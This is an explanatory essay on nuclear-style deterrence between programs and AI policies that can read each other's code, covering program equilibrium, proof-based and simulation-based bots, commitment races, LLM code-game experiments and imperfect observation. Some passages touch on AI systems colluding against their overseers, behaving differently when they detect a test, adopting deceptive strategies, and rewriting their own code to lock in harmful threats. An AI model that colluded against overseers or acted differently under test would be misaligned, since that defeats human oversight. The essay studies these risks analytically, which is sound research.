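In this model, both sides stayed at peace below the threshold, apart from the original risk of error, and both attacked above it. Small suspicions did not feed on one another until they became large, although Schelling had expected them to. The risk could grow gradually once he added warning systems. A side that fears attack can set its system to respond to weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer real attacks but reacts to more false alarms. That makes it more dangerous to the other side, which then has reason to do the same. Retraining an AI policy during a crisis to react to fainter signs of attack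 could set off the same process.

The threshold depends on how much advantage surprise gives. If both sides' forces could survive a first strike so well that a side gained only 0.1 by launching one and lost only 0.1 by suffering one, the rival would prefer to wait until P reached 0.9. Schelling concluded that a state may benefit from making itself less able to surprise its enemy, or even from paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

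## What if each side could read the other's decision procedure?

Padlocks and warning systems make a surprise attack harder, but each side still has to guess how the other will decide. Letting each side read the other's decision procedure would remove the guesswork. The owner of a computer program can publish its code, which no government can do with its leader's mind. Game theorists have studied programs that read one another since the 1980s. They usually assume the programs read each other perfectly, so their results show the most that openness could do for deterrence.

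### Games between programs

The standard model comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program then runs with the other's text as input, and its output becomes its player's action.

Tennenholtz's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Two strangers can each take $1 or give the other $3. If both give, each ends up with $3, and if both take, each ends up with $1. But taking leaves a player $1 better off than giving, whatever the other does, so two selfish players both take. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

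Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Researchers call this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots match, so each player gets $3. A player who submits anything else makes the other's CliqueBot defect, and gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares the programs' text without analysing what they do. An extra space in one copy would end cooperation, and so would writing the rule in a different order, as "defect if the texts differ, otherwise cooperate". The owners would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which would be hard for two rival militaries.

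### Searching for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analyse one that later work calls DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every proof up to some maximum length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can get DupocBot to cooperate while defecting itself.

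When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough. This is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. Critch and colleagues posed the problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both copies would defect.

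The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It concerns statements that would be true if they were provable. If a proof system can prove that a statement P has this property, then it can prove P itself. Here P is "both bots cooperate". The argument gets around the apparent circle with a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then both bots cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
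2. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S is provable. Combined with S itself, this gives a proof that both bots cooperate.
3. The bots' code makes them cooperate if they can prove that they will. So if S is provable, both bots cooperate.
4. Step 3 is the same statement as S, so the argument so far has proved S.
5. Since S is true and provable, both bots cooperate. The whole argument is a proof of cooperation, and the bots can find it.

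The same logic can also produce conflict. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection will find a proof that they both defect, and they do, even though the program sounds friendlier than DupocBot. Critch and colleagues warn that, similarly, two human institutions that cooperate only because they do not understand each other could turn hostile once they become transparent to each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since worked out what happens when this program meets DupocBot, a case that Critch and colleagues had left open, with results checked by computer.

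In the deterrence game, the target could use a similar program that attacks unless it finds a proof that the deterrer's program will punish an attack and will not punish restraint. With such a proof, p1, the chance of punishment after an attack, would be 1, and p0, the chance of punishment after restraint, would be 0. The difference would be 1, ten times the gap needed for the threat to work. A readable program can therefore provide both the threat and the assurance, which human leaders find difficult to do together.

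The deterrer still has to make its program easy to analyse. DupocBot defects against a program whose code is too complex for its proof search, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it rewards others for being legible. In the deterrence game, a target could attack a deterrer that was certain to retaliate because the target could not find a proof that it would.

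### Running the other program

A program could simulate the other program instead of proving what it will do. The obvious version cooperates if the other program cooperates in the simulation. But if both sides submit this version, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) showed how to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. Each program has a small probability, say 5 per cent, of cooperating without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, a program somewhere in the chain of simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further. Each program above it copies that choice, so both cooperate. At 5 per cent, this takes 19 simulations on average.

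Simulation also makes exploitation unprofitable. In the $1 and $3 game, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets $4 in 5 per cent of cases and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.15. It would have made $3 by cooperating.

With three or more players, the method's simulations can multiply without end, because a program that simulates two opponents starts, on average, nearly two new simulations for each one it runs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which set how deep the simulations go. In a standoff among the United States, Russia and China, all three would need to trust the source of those numbers.

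### What the folk theorem allows

Program equilibria can support much more than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proved a "folk theorem" that describes every set of payoffs they can produce. The players must be able to reach those payoffs by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. Each player must also get at least as much as it could secure if all the others were trying to minimize its payoff.

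The proof uses a longer version of CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same text, which gives each player a part in the agreed outcome and specifies how the others will punish anyone who submits a different one. The players can have different roles, such as deterrer and target, because what each copy does can depend on which player it is acting for. Every program has to finish running, which Tennenholtz guaranteed by using a language without loops. The model assumes that the code each side reads is the code that will run.

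The name comes from an older result about repeated games, in which patient players can sustain cooperation because they will meet again. Readable programs make the same kind of cooperation possible in a game played only once. This is useful for deterrence because nobody can count on a second round after a nuclear war.

To apply the theorem to the deterrence game, we need the lowest payoff that each side can force on the other. If the deterrer punishes no matter what, the target's best choice is to attack, which gives it −90. If the target attacks no matter what, the deterrer's best choice is to let the attack pass, which gives it −5. Any achievable outcome that gives the target at least −90 and the deterrer at least −5 can therefore be a program equilibrium.

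Peace qualifies, because it gives both sides 0. An unpunished attack also qualifies, with 10 for the target and −5 for the deterrer. So does a mix in which the target attacks half the time and the deterrer never responds, which averages 5 for the target and −2.5 for the deterrer. A punished attack does not qualify, because the deterrer gets −20. Openness therefore rules out the war that both sides want to avoid, at least in equilibrium, but it does not determine which side gives way.

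### Who gives way?

Suppose the deterrer publishes a program that retaliates if and only if the target attacks. A deterrer that could not commit would back down after an attack, but once the program is running, the deterrer no longer makes that choice. The target can read the program and see that attacking will give it a payoff of −90, so its best response is to hold back.

But the target can publish a program too. If that program attacks no matter what the deterrer does, retaliation can't prevent the attack, so the deterrer's best reply is a program that does not retaliate.

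Each side can choose between a fixed program, which ignores the other's code, and a flexible one, which adapts to it. The flexible attacker attacks unless the deterrer's code would punish an attack. The flexible deterrer punishes an attack unless the attacker's code would attack regardless.

| | Fixed retaliator | Flexible retaliator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacker | target −90, deterrer −20 | target 10, deterrer −5 |
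| Flexible attacker | target 0, deterrer 0 | target 0, deterrer 0 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, a flexible attacker faces a fixed retaliator and doesn't attack. In the other, a fixed attacker faces a flexible retaliator and attacks without retaliation. Two flexible programs would also avoid an attack, but this isn't an equilibrium because the attacker could raise its payoff from 0 to 10 by switching to the fixed attack program.

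In both equilibria, the side that adapts to the other's code gives way, so the ability to read can be a weakness. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium in which the players choose definite actions is still an equilibrium when they submit programs instead, because they can submit programs that ignore each other's code. Mutual reading adds possibilities, including a believable threat, without removing the original equilibria.

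The payoffs do give the deterrer some advantage. Let u be the chance that the deterrer has submitted the fixed retaliator. The fixed attacker then earns 10 − 100 × u on average, while the flexible attacker earns 0. The fixed attacker is the better choice only if u is below 0.1, so the target has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the deterrer will adapt. That might be hard to believe of a state that has kept the same retaliation program for years.

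### The race to commit first

Each owner wants to submit a fixed program that the other side reads before choosing its own. If the target does this first, it gets 10 and the deterrer gets −5. If the deterrer does it first, both get 0. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the resulting rush to commit.

The classic example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash. In the deterrence game, the crash corresponds to a fixed attacker meeting a fixed retaliator, with payoffs of −90 for the target and −20 for the deterrer.

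A side commits "first" if its rival learns of that commitment before making its own, regardless of which came earlier in time. A deterrer could protect itself by refusing to look at the target's code until its own program was in place. But if both sides refuse to look, they can end up with programs that lead to war.

Kokotajlo's main worry is that the race rewards committing before thinking. Two AI systems might each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, using slightly different definitions of bullying. When they meet years later, each could see the other's reasonable demand as bullying. More thought might help agents foresee this and choose better commitments, but Kokotajlo argues that they still have a reason to hurry, because waiting gives the other side time to commit.

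Threats that are harmful to carry out are fairly rare among people, but they may be more common among AI systems. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, while an AI system could do so by altering its code. Kokotajlo presents this as a possible danger, without claiming to know how serious it is. The argument applies mainly to agents that care only about consequences and usually give in to credible threats.

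Nobody has found a generally accepted solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem, partly by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

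Openness can also expose things an owner has good reason to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries are close to war over territory. One has a strong army and could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm this, but the inspectors would also discover which of two sites is its weak point. The rival would launch a sneak attack if it knew the weak point, but would not risk one on a 50 per cent guess. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, and the war goes ahead. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that programs could solve this by revealing the information only to a program committed to the agreed settlement. They describe this as an ideal that current systems cannot reach.

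### Language models that read each other's code

Until recently, research on these games was almost entirely theoretical, because few people write programs to negotiate with other programs. Language models can now write and analyse code on demand, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses them to study the games in practice.

The researchers first tested whether models could read a strategy. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the 12, was right 87.6 per cent of the time. It still scored 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their names. Much stronger models have appeared since,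 but the test used only short programs and a simple opponent.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches of ten rounds. In each round, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the two new programs then played ten turns of a game. Each program also received the other's current code as it ran.

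One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes one.

The agents responded to each other. Another model, GPT-4o, classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first round as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Agents instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not do substantially better than those opponents. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, so more than one outcome was stable, as in the theory.

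This is only weak evidence that reading code sustained the cooperation. Each game lasted ten turns, so a program could reward or punish its opponent's last move without reading its code. The programs did most of their code-reading in the first round, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and relied on the history of play. Neither game involved a threat to punish a single irreversible act, where there would be no history to use.

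### Why weights are not a readable program

The agents in these experiments were neural networks, but the programs they exchanged were ordinary Python code. A learned policy usually has no such code, so its owner could publish only the network's numerical weights.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, explain why one network cannot simply take another as input. A modern network can have billions of weights, so a network reading it would need an enormous input. If each network has to read the other, enlarging one means enlarging the other, which means enlarging the first again. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. Rearranging the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file but not what the network does. A layer of 100 units can be arranged in about 10^158 ways.

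Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the networks with code. The two sides take turns. On each turn, a language model reads the opponent's program, writes a program in reply, and revises it using error messages and scores from test games. With o4-mini writing the code, the method quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse towards the end of the run.

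In all these tasks, the two agents gained by helping each other, so neither had a reason to threaten or deceive. The method also does not make an existing network readable. To use it, an owner would have to replace the network with the written program, which might perform worse at the tasks the network had learned. If the owner kept the network and published a program meant to describe it, the rival would still have to find out whether the description was accurate.

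The three ways of using another program's code differ in how well they work on a published network. Text matching works if both sides run the same file, but it fails if one side rearranges or retrains its copy. A match also shows only that the two networks are the same, not that either would retaliate. The owners could wrap the network in a short, readable program that decides what to do when the files match, but the network would still decide everything else.

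Proof is the most informative method, but also the hardest to apply to neural networks. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Interpretability research might eventually make such proofs easier. Until then, a target that insists on proof has to respond the same way to a network that would certainly retaliate and to one that never would.

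The target can simulate the deterrer's network without understanding it, as long as it has a copy that runs. It could feed the copy an invented attack to see whether it retaliates, then feed it a quiet day to see whether it does nothing. Each run shows only how the network responds to one input. To rely on the results, the target has to know that the deterrer will use the same network in a crisis, and that the network's input during a real attack would closely resemble the invented one.

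## What is left when the procedure is seen only in part or with error?

A rival rarely gets a working copy of the other side's policy along with proof that it is the one in use. It is more likely to have a few test results, a description from the owner, or a stolen file that may be out of date. Such evidence has gaps, and some of it is wrong. Gaps and errors weaken a commitment in different ways.

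### Changes the other side cannot see

CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, works because it can detect any change in the text of the opponent's program. If each program could detect only which company wrote the other, a player could replace a cooperative program with a defecting one from the same company. The opponent's program would go on cooperating, so the player would gain from the switch.

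In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. They say a player has undetectable deviations if it can switch to a program that takes any action the player chooses and leaves the opponent's belief unchanged, whichever program the player starts with and whatever belief that program receives.

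They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which nobody randomises, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take any pure program equilibrium and look at the two actions it produces. Call them a for the first player and b for the second.
2. Let x be the first player's best reply to b.
3. The first player can submit a program that plays x and looks the same as its old one. The second player's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays b.
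4. The swap gives the first player the best payoff available against b. But no swap can improve a player's payoff in an equilibrium, so a must already have been a best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to the second player. Each action is a best reply to the other, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Every pure Nash equilibrium survives, as it does under full transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

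Duclaux and colleagues' theorem can be applied to the deterrence game, though they do not discuss deterrence. The deterrer chooses whether its policy retaliates after an attack, and the target chooses whether to attack. Under the theorem, both of the game's pure Nash equilibria remain, "retaliate, hold back" and "do not retaliate, attack", so peace is still possible when neither side can see what the other has changed.

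The deterrer loses a way to bring about peace. If the target can read the policy before it acts, the deterrer can adopt one that retaliates, and the target will hold back. If the target cannot tell a policy that retaliates from one that doesn't, the deterrer's choice between them has no effect on what the target does. Peace then depends on both sides already expecting it.

The proof applies to each player separately, so making the target's policy readable does not solve the problem. If the deterrer can change its own policy unseen, that policy must still be the best reply to what the target does.

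A neural network may come close to meeting this demanding definition. An owner can often retrain a network to respond differently to one kind of input while leaving most of its other behaviour nearly unchanged. If the rival has only seen the network's responses to a list of test inputs, the owner can still change the network's response to anything not on the list. Duclaux and colleagues add that testing can discourage such changes only if the policy cannot distinguish a real encounter from a test.

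### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues simulated cases between full transparency and none. They used eight small programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. At 48 per cent, for example, the signal is about as informative as one that narrows eight equally likely programs to three.

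These signals could mistake a program for one that acted similarly against the other programs in the set (behavioural signals) or for one with similar source code (code signals). Each program also had a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperated only if it assigned at least 80 per cent probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew that opponent's identity.

Cooperation appeared abruptly. At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at 47 per cent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. The thresholds for both kinds of signal were:

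| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 57% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, including full transparency. To see which equilibrium would prevail, the researchers simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. None below it did, and nearly all of those ended in mutual defection.

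The last row of the table shows that a program with a caution of 1 needs complete transparency to cooperate, which is discouraging for a government that wants certainty before it shows restraint. Less cautious programs can cooperate on partial evidence, but they can be wrong. The belief-based version of DupocBot loses the original's guarantee against exploitation, because the real opponent may not be one of the programs it has reasoned about.

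The thresholds are tentative, partly because a few matchups depend on an unsolved problem about the length of mathematical proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports cooperation, but at higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and then disappear as transparency rises. The simulations also covered only eight programs and a game without threats. Duclaux and colleagues were worried about cooperation because in their setting it meant AI systems colluding against the people overseeing them.

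In this model, the same program always leads its opponent to the same belief. Real intelligence about a rival also contains random errors, which can undermine a commitment even when they are very rare.

### A report that is almost always right

Bagwell (1992), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that even a small error in observation can remove the advantage of commitment. The usual theory assumes that one side moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell dropped only the assumption of perfect observation.

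His example resembles two firms choosing how much to produce. The leader moves first and either behaves normally or pushes by producing more. The follower then yields or competes. Turocy (2016) works through the example by computer in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pushes | leader 5, follower 2 | leader 3, follower 1 |
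| Leader behaves normally | leader 6, follower 3 | leader 4, follower 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, it yields when the leader pushes and competes when the leader behaves normally. The leader therefore pushes and gets 5 instead of 4. If the follower sees nothing, the leader does better by behaving normally whatever the follower does. The leader therefore behaves normally, the follower competes, and both get 4.

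Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will push, and receives a report that is right 99 per cent of the time. If the report is "normal", the follower concludes that it must be one of the rare errors and yields anyway. But if the follower yields whatever the report is, the leader can switch to normal behaviour and get 6. So the follower cannot be certain that the leader will push, and this is not an equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium left is that of the game where the follower sees nothing. The same reasoning applies to a report that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

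Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if nobody randomises. They showed that Bagwell's game also always has a mixed-strategy equilibrium whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

With a 99 per cent accurate report, the leader in this equilibrium pushes 99 per cent of the time. A report of "normal" is then equally likely to be true or false, because the leader chooses "normal" as rarely as the report is wrong. The follower can therefore no longer dismiss the report. It always yields after a report of a push and yields about 49 per cent of the time after a report of "normal", which makes the leader indifferent between its two choices. Turocy finds that this equilibrium lasts as long as the report is right at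 least three-quarters of the time.

Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) objected to this rescue in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*. They pointed out that the pure equilibrium is strict, meaning that a player who alone departs from it does worse. In a mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises is indifferent between the options and so has no incentive to choose them in the right proportions. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory for choosing among equilibria selected the mixed one, but Adolph and Wolfstetter thought it odd to reject a strict equilibrium in favour of a weaker one.

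Adolph and Wolfstetter's own model is closer to deterrence. A monopolist faces a possible competitor in one town after another, and fighting a competitor costs both firms money. Earlier work had shown that most competitors stay away if they even slightly suspect that the monopolist is a type that always fights. Adolph and Wolfstetter instead assumed that the monopolist might be able to choose a binding plan, which competitors see with a small error. They ruled out random plans. In the only equilibrium, every competitor enters and the monopolist never fights, so it gains nothing from commitment or reputation.

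The difference matters for learned policies because training might produce one that retaliates even if its owner never decided that it should.

### The deterrence game with an unreliable report

None of these papers analyses the deterrence game used here, so the following figures are new and come from applying their method to it. The deterrer first adopts either a retaliating or a non-retaliating policy. The target then receives a report of which policy the deterrer adopted, and decides whether to attack. The report is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

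If attacks never happen by accident, the peaceful equilibrium survives the noise. The target expects retaliation, ignores the report and holds back. A policy that retaliates and one that doesn't then both give the deterrer 0, so it has no reason to drop the retaliating one. But this result is fragile because it depends on an exact tie between the two payoffs. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, proved that at least one outcome of the noise-free game survives small noise in almost all games, but stressed that exact ties can break their result.

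If attacks can happen by accident, the deterrer is no longer indifferent between retaliating and not retaliating when the target means to hold back. Suppose that an attack still happens 1 per cent of the time in that case, perhaps because of a faulty sensor or a disobedient officer. The deterrer then loses an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 if its policy is to retaliate, and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 if it is not. If the target ignores the report and holds back either way, the deterrer can reduce its average loss by 0.15 by secretly giving up retaliation, so "retaliate, hold back" is no longer an equilibrium. "Do not retaliate, attack" still is, because retaliating against a target that attacks regardless would raise the deterrer's loss from 5 to 20.

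Deterrence can survive if both sides randomise. The deterrer adopts the retaliating policy with probability x. The target holds back after a report that the deterrer would retaliate, and attacks with probability y after a report that it would not. Each side's probability must make the other side indifferent between its options.

The deterrer's indifference determines y. A retaliating policy faces an attack by accident 1 per cent of the time. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the target attacks only if the report is wrong and it then chooses to attack, so the total chance of attack is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × y. For a non-retaliating policy, the report is right 95 per cent of the time, so the chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 × y. Retaliation makes each attack cost 20 instead of 5, so the two policies cost the same when

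20 × (0.01 + 0.0495y) = 5 × (0.01 + 0.9405y).

This simplifies to 0.15 = 3.7125y, so y is about 0.04. The target attacks after only 4 per cent of the reports that the deterrer will not retaliate.

The target's indifference determines x. As before, it is indifferent when it puts the chance of retaliation at 10 per cent. (Accidents do not change this, because they happen whatever the target intends.) Reports of no retaliation come from retaliating policies with probability 0.05x and from non-retaliating ones with probability 0.95 × (1 − x). The first has to be 10 per cent of the total:

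0.05x = 0.1 × (0.05x + 0.95 × (1 − x)).

This gives x = 0.095 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.68, so the deterrer adopts the retaliating policy about 68 per cent of the time. After a report of retaliation, the target puts the chance of retaliation at about 98 per cent, which makes an attack worth about −88, so the target is clearly better off holding back.

In this equilibrium, attacks happen 1.2 per cent of the time against retaliating policies and 4.8 per cent of the time against non-retaliating ones, or about 2.4 per cent overall. Nearly half of them are accidents. The deterrer loses 0.24 on average, compared with 5 in the equilibrium where the target always attacks. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

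| Chance the report is wrong | Deterrer adopts retaliation | Target attacks after report of no retaliation | Attacks overall | Deterrer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 3% | 1.3% | −0.21 |
| 5% | 68% | 4% | 2.4% | −0.24 |
| 15% | 39% | 12% | 8% | −0.56 |
| 19% | 32% | 61% | 38% | −2.48 |

Deterrence weakens slowly at first as the error rate rises, and then very quickly. Retaliating raises the deterrer's loss from an attack from 5 to 20, so a policy of retaliation is worth adopting only if it cuts the number of attacks to a quarter or less. If the target's reports about the policy are wrong with probability e, attacks that depend on those reports fall that far only when e is below 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20 per cent. Retaliation cannot prevent accidents, which lowers the limit to about 19.4 per cent. Above that, the only equilibrium is for the target to attack and the deterrer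 to do nothing.

Below the limit, a third equilibrium is nearly as bad for the deterrer. At 5 per cent error, the deterrer adopts retaliation only 0.6 per cent of the time. The target attacks after every report of no retaliation and after 19 per cent of reports of retaliation, so it attacks about 96 per cent of the time. Turocy's calculations for Bagwell's game show the same pattern, with one equilibrium without commitment, one with a little and one with a lot. An accurate report makes deterrence possible but does not rule out the other equilibria.

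### Looking only sometimes

Examining a rival's policy also takes money and effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that even when it takes little of either, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games between firms that set quantities or prices are the same as if the follower could not see the leader's move at all. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's. A follower that is sure of what the leader has done will not spend anything to check, and a leader that expects no check has no reason to keep the commitment.

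The deterrence game, which has only two possible policies, tolerates imperfect observation better. Suppose the target can give up 0.1 of its payoff to learn for certain which policy the deterrer has adopted, and accidents still happen 1 per cent of the time. In one equilibrium, the target checks 3 per cent of the time and otherwise holds back, while the deterrer adopts retaliation 99 per cent of the time. Giving up retaliation would reduce the deterrer's average loss from accidents by 0.15, but the target would find out and attack 3 per cent of the time, raising the average loss by the same amount. The target also breaks even, because about one check in a hundred reveals an opportunity worth 10, which offsets the 0.1 it gives up per check. Occasional checks are therefore enough to sustain deterrence, although "do not retaliate, attack" remains an equilibrium.

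A deterrer may also be unsure whether its rival can see anything at all. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, analyse a market in which the leader knows only the chance that the follower can observe its choice. In their example, commitment still works without randomising if that chance is at least 75 per cent.

The corresponding figure for the deterrence game is far lower. Retaliation is worth keeping if the deterrer thinks there is at least a 3 per cent chance that the target has stolen a complete and current copy of the policy and can tell for certain whether the deterrer would retaliate. This holds even if a target without a copy never attacks. The threshold is low because the deterrer gains little by giving up retaliation and loses a lot if it is attacked. But the bad equilibrium, in which a target without a copy attacks, disappears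 only when the chance that the target has a copy exceeds about 76 per cent. Between 3 and 76 per cent, the outcome still depends on what each side expects.

These results show that occasionally observing the procedure without error can deter more effectively than always having an unreliable report of it. In this game, a report that is wrong a quarter of the time cannot support deterrence at all, even if it is always available.

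### When the owner is unsure too

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also object more generally that Bagwell's result requires the follower to be completely certain about something it has not seen. In practice, there is always some doubt about another person's rationality, preferences or beliefs. That doubt makes looking valuable, and it can make commitment valuable too. They acknowledge that this argument is more a new perspective than a new theorem about commitment.

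Opaque policies create plenty of such doubt, because an owner may order a policy that retaliates and unknowingly get one that does not. Suppose training fails in this way 10 per cent of the time, and the target receives a report on the finished policy that has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the report says that the policy will not retaliate, the target should take it seriously, because failed training is a more likely explanation than a false report. The chance that the policy would retaliate is then only about 8 per cent, so the target attacks. If the report says that the policy will retaliate, the target holds back.

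Because the target now responds to the report, the deterrer does better by trying to train a policy that retaliates, which gives it an average payoff of −0.85, than by choosing one that does not, which gives it −4.95. Neither side is indifferent between its options, so neither has to randomise. Unreliable training restores the commitment that perfect training would have undermined, but attacks happen about 12 per cent of the time, nearly always because the training has failed. If the failure rate were below about 8 per cent, the target would dismiss reports of a non-retaliating policy as errors, and the deterrer would again be tempted to give up retaliation.

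For this to work, the target has to examine the policy itself, not the owner's orders. It would learn nothing new from the orders, since it already expects the owner to ask for retaliation. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* draws a similar distinction. When a follower could pay to see how hard the leader had tried, but not how well the effort had worked, commitment lost all its value. The result was significantly different when the follower could pay to see how well the effort had worked.

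### Threats that are partly random

A deterrer might also commit to retaliating only some of the time, as in a threat that leaves something to chance. The target cannot observe the probability of retaliation directly and must estimate it from the past responses it has seen.

Similar problems arise in security games, where guards vary their patrols at random. Analysts often assume that an attacker can watch long enough to learn the pattern. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies what changes when the attacker can observe some aspects of the defence but not others. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies attackers who see everything, but only a limited number of times.

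Muthukumar and Sahai find that the random commitment that is best in theory is usually fragile. The deterrer wants to threaten no more than it must, so it sets the commitment exactly at the point where the target would change its choice. Even a tiny error in the target's estimate can then lead it to choose what the deterrer wants to prevent. The deterrer can fix this by moving the commitment slightly back from that point. As the number of observations grows, the result approaches what the deterrer could have achieved with perfect observation.

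Suppose the target has seen 20 responses and attacks if fewer than 10 per cent of them were retaliation. If the true chance of retaliation is 10 per cent, the target will see none or one, and so attack, 39 per cent of the time. If the true chance is 30 per cent, it will make that mistake less than 1 per cent of the time. Retaliating more often raises the deterrer's average loss per attack from 6.5 to 9.5, but it also makes attacks far less frequent.

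### What people and learning systems do

Bagwell's argument requires a follower who dismisses a report because it contradicts what the follower expected. Huck and Müller (1998) tested whether people reason this way in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. They had 120 economics students play a version of Bagwell's game for money over five rounds, changing partners every round. In one group followers saw the leader's choice, in another they saw a report of it that was right 99 per cent of the time, and in the third the report was right 90 per cent of the time.

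Each student acting as leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, decided how to respond and only then opened the envelope.

With 1 per cent error, 13 of the 20 leaders pushed in the first round and 19 did in the last, the opposite of what Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts. With 10 per cent error, only 7 of 20 pushed at first, but 14 did by the fifth round. Huck and Müller ran another ten-round session at 10 per cent error with 22 new students, and 9 of the 11 leaders pushed in each of the last three rounds. Leaders pushed less consistently with no error than with 1 per cent error. Huck and Müller suspected that the leaders with perfectly visible choices were bored.

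Commitment survived because followers generally believed the report. After a report that the leader had pushed, they competed in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned that pushing worked and kept doing it. The results fit van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium reasonably well, but they also fit a simpler explanation in which followers believed the reports and leaders noticed. There were too few reports of "normal" behaviour to distinguish the two explanations with confidence.

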